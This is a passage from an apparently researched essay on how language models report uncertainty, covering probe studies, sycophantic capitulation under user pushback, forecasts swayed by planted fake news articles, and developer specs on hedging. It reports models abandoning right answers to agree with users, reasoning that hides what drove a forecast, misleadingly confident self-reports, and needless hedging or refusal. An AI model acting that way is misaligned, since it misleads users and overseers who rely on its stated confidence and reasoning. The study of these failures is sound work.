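| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Eternis-Forecaster was nearly calibrated when it stated a probability below 50%, but answers it rated at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those it rated at 75% were right 44%. The researchers conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

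For Eternis-Forecaster, that conclusion seems too strong. The probe had learned from settled questions how often the model was right, but the researchers compared it with the model's uncorrected stated probabilities. The two ranked answers about equally well, so a simple correction that turned 93% into 70% might have closed most of the gap without anyone looking inside the model. In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers corrected the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, and the corrected confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

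GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence because its probe was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which no such correction can achieve. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in ranking was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

The study also tested whether the model's written reasoning shows what its forecasts depend on. The researchers removed news articles from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, so a reader would have had no sign that the article mattered. In the 32B version, stated confidence was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned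 first, so most of the confidence doesn't seem to come from the reasoning.

Lying means saying something one doesn't believe, and none of this shows that the models do that. A probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. But the user is misled whether or not the model is lying. Developers could show users the probe's estimate or train the model to state it. Sarfati and colleagues suggest training the model but warn that this might damage the internal signal. Some caution about the study is reasonable because its researchers work for Eternis, which built the forecaster, and Goodfire, whose AI platform ran the experiments with human feedback.

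Dai and colleagues found that asking a model to rate its confidence in its forecast doesn't recover the missing information. The spread of its repeated forecasts was a better guide to its errors, although less so for the most uncertain forecasts.

### When the user pushes back

Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and the user says it is wrong. If users dispute 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the objection halves the odds that the answer is right, from 4:1 to 2:1. The model should lower its confidence to 67% and keep its answer. If the user then repeats the objection without a new argument, the model's confidence should barely change.

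Models have often done worse than this. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and others disputed the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases. Giving way led to a right answer in 44% of all cases and a wrong one in 15%. It often helped, but a user can't rely on it if the model also abandons right answers.

Another 2025 experiment, by Dharshan Kumaran and others, helps to explain why models can seem both stubborn and too easily swayed. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became too confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it. But they also gave much more weight to advice that disagreed with them than to advice that agreed, in a way that doesn't fit Bayes' rule.

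These models are now old, and neither study involved training on forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues come closer by testing Eternis-Forecaster, which was trained on scored forecasts. They added one fabricated news article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. In 81% of cases, the model's forecast followed the article and its reasoning openly cited it. The forecast followed the article without mentioning it in only 2.5% of cases, and the model mentioned the article but resisted it in about 15%. So even after this training, the model was open about its sources but easily misled by them.

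Being misled by a fabricated article is different from giving in to an insistent user, and believing a plausible news report is often reasonable. Still, practice with genuine articles does little to teach a model when to distrust what it reads. None of the forecasting experiments described so far measured whether training makes a model more or less likely to give in to a user.

Models can also mislead users without any pressure, by stating doubtful claims flatly. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and others showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, which the usual wording didn't convey, people's estimates became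 more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, especially when mistakes could have serious consequences. It ranked the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

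This ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. Suppose the five results earn 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. Hedging is then never the best choice, because a confident answer scores more on average when the model is over 50% sure, and giving no answer scores more when it is less sure. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead, hedging is best between 50% and 75%. A model therefore needs to know both how likely a confident mistake is and how bad it would be.

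The same document told models not to state percentages unless a user or developer asked for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". This probably makes conversation more natural, but it is nearly the opposite of superforecaster training. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "I think", and readers may take it to mean anything from 55% to 90%.

OpenAI didn't accept a bare admission of ignorance as humility either. In one of its examples, refusing to attempt a mathematics problem because it was too hard counted as a violation, while trying, failing and saying so counted as only a minor fault. OpenAI also told models in the document not to change their position just to agree with a user.

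The company replaced this version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new structure built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

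Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and character the company wants its models to have. They reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A set of outside notes on the document lists calibration among its honesty standards, along with avoiding "epistemic cowardice", or giving vague answers to stay out of trouble.

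Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Philosophers disagree about humility in a similar way: some think it requires accurate confidence, and others think it requires a trait that shows in everything a person does. Rules are easier to check, but a trait might help in situations that no rule covers, if training can produce one.

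Neither document proves how models behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says the same of its current models and the new Model Spec, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, but those scores cover much more than honesty about uncertainty.

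### What hedging costs

Both companies discourage needless hedging, and there is some evidence about how hedging affects users. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes.

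Hedges help users only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time and adds "I'm not sure" to everything, its users learn nothing about which answers to check. They can check every answer, which wastes much of the time the model was supposed to save, or learn to ignore the warning.

Declining to answer has a more direct drawback. When Gemini 3 Pro abstained from questions on which its two answers disagreed, its accuracy fell by ten percentage points, but the scores Kalai and colleagues report imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. It therefore lost roughly one right answer for every two wrong answers it avoided. That tradeoff is excellent for questions about drug doses but probably poor for film suggestions.
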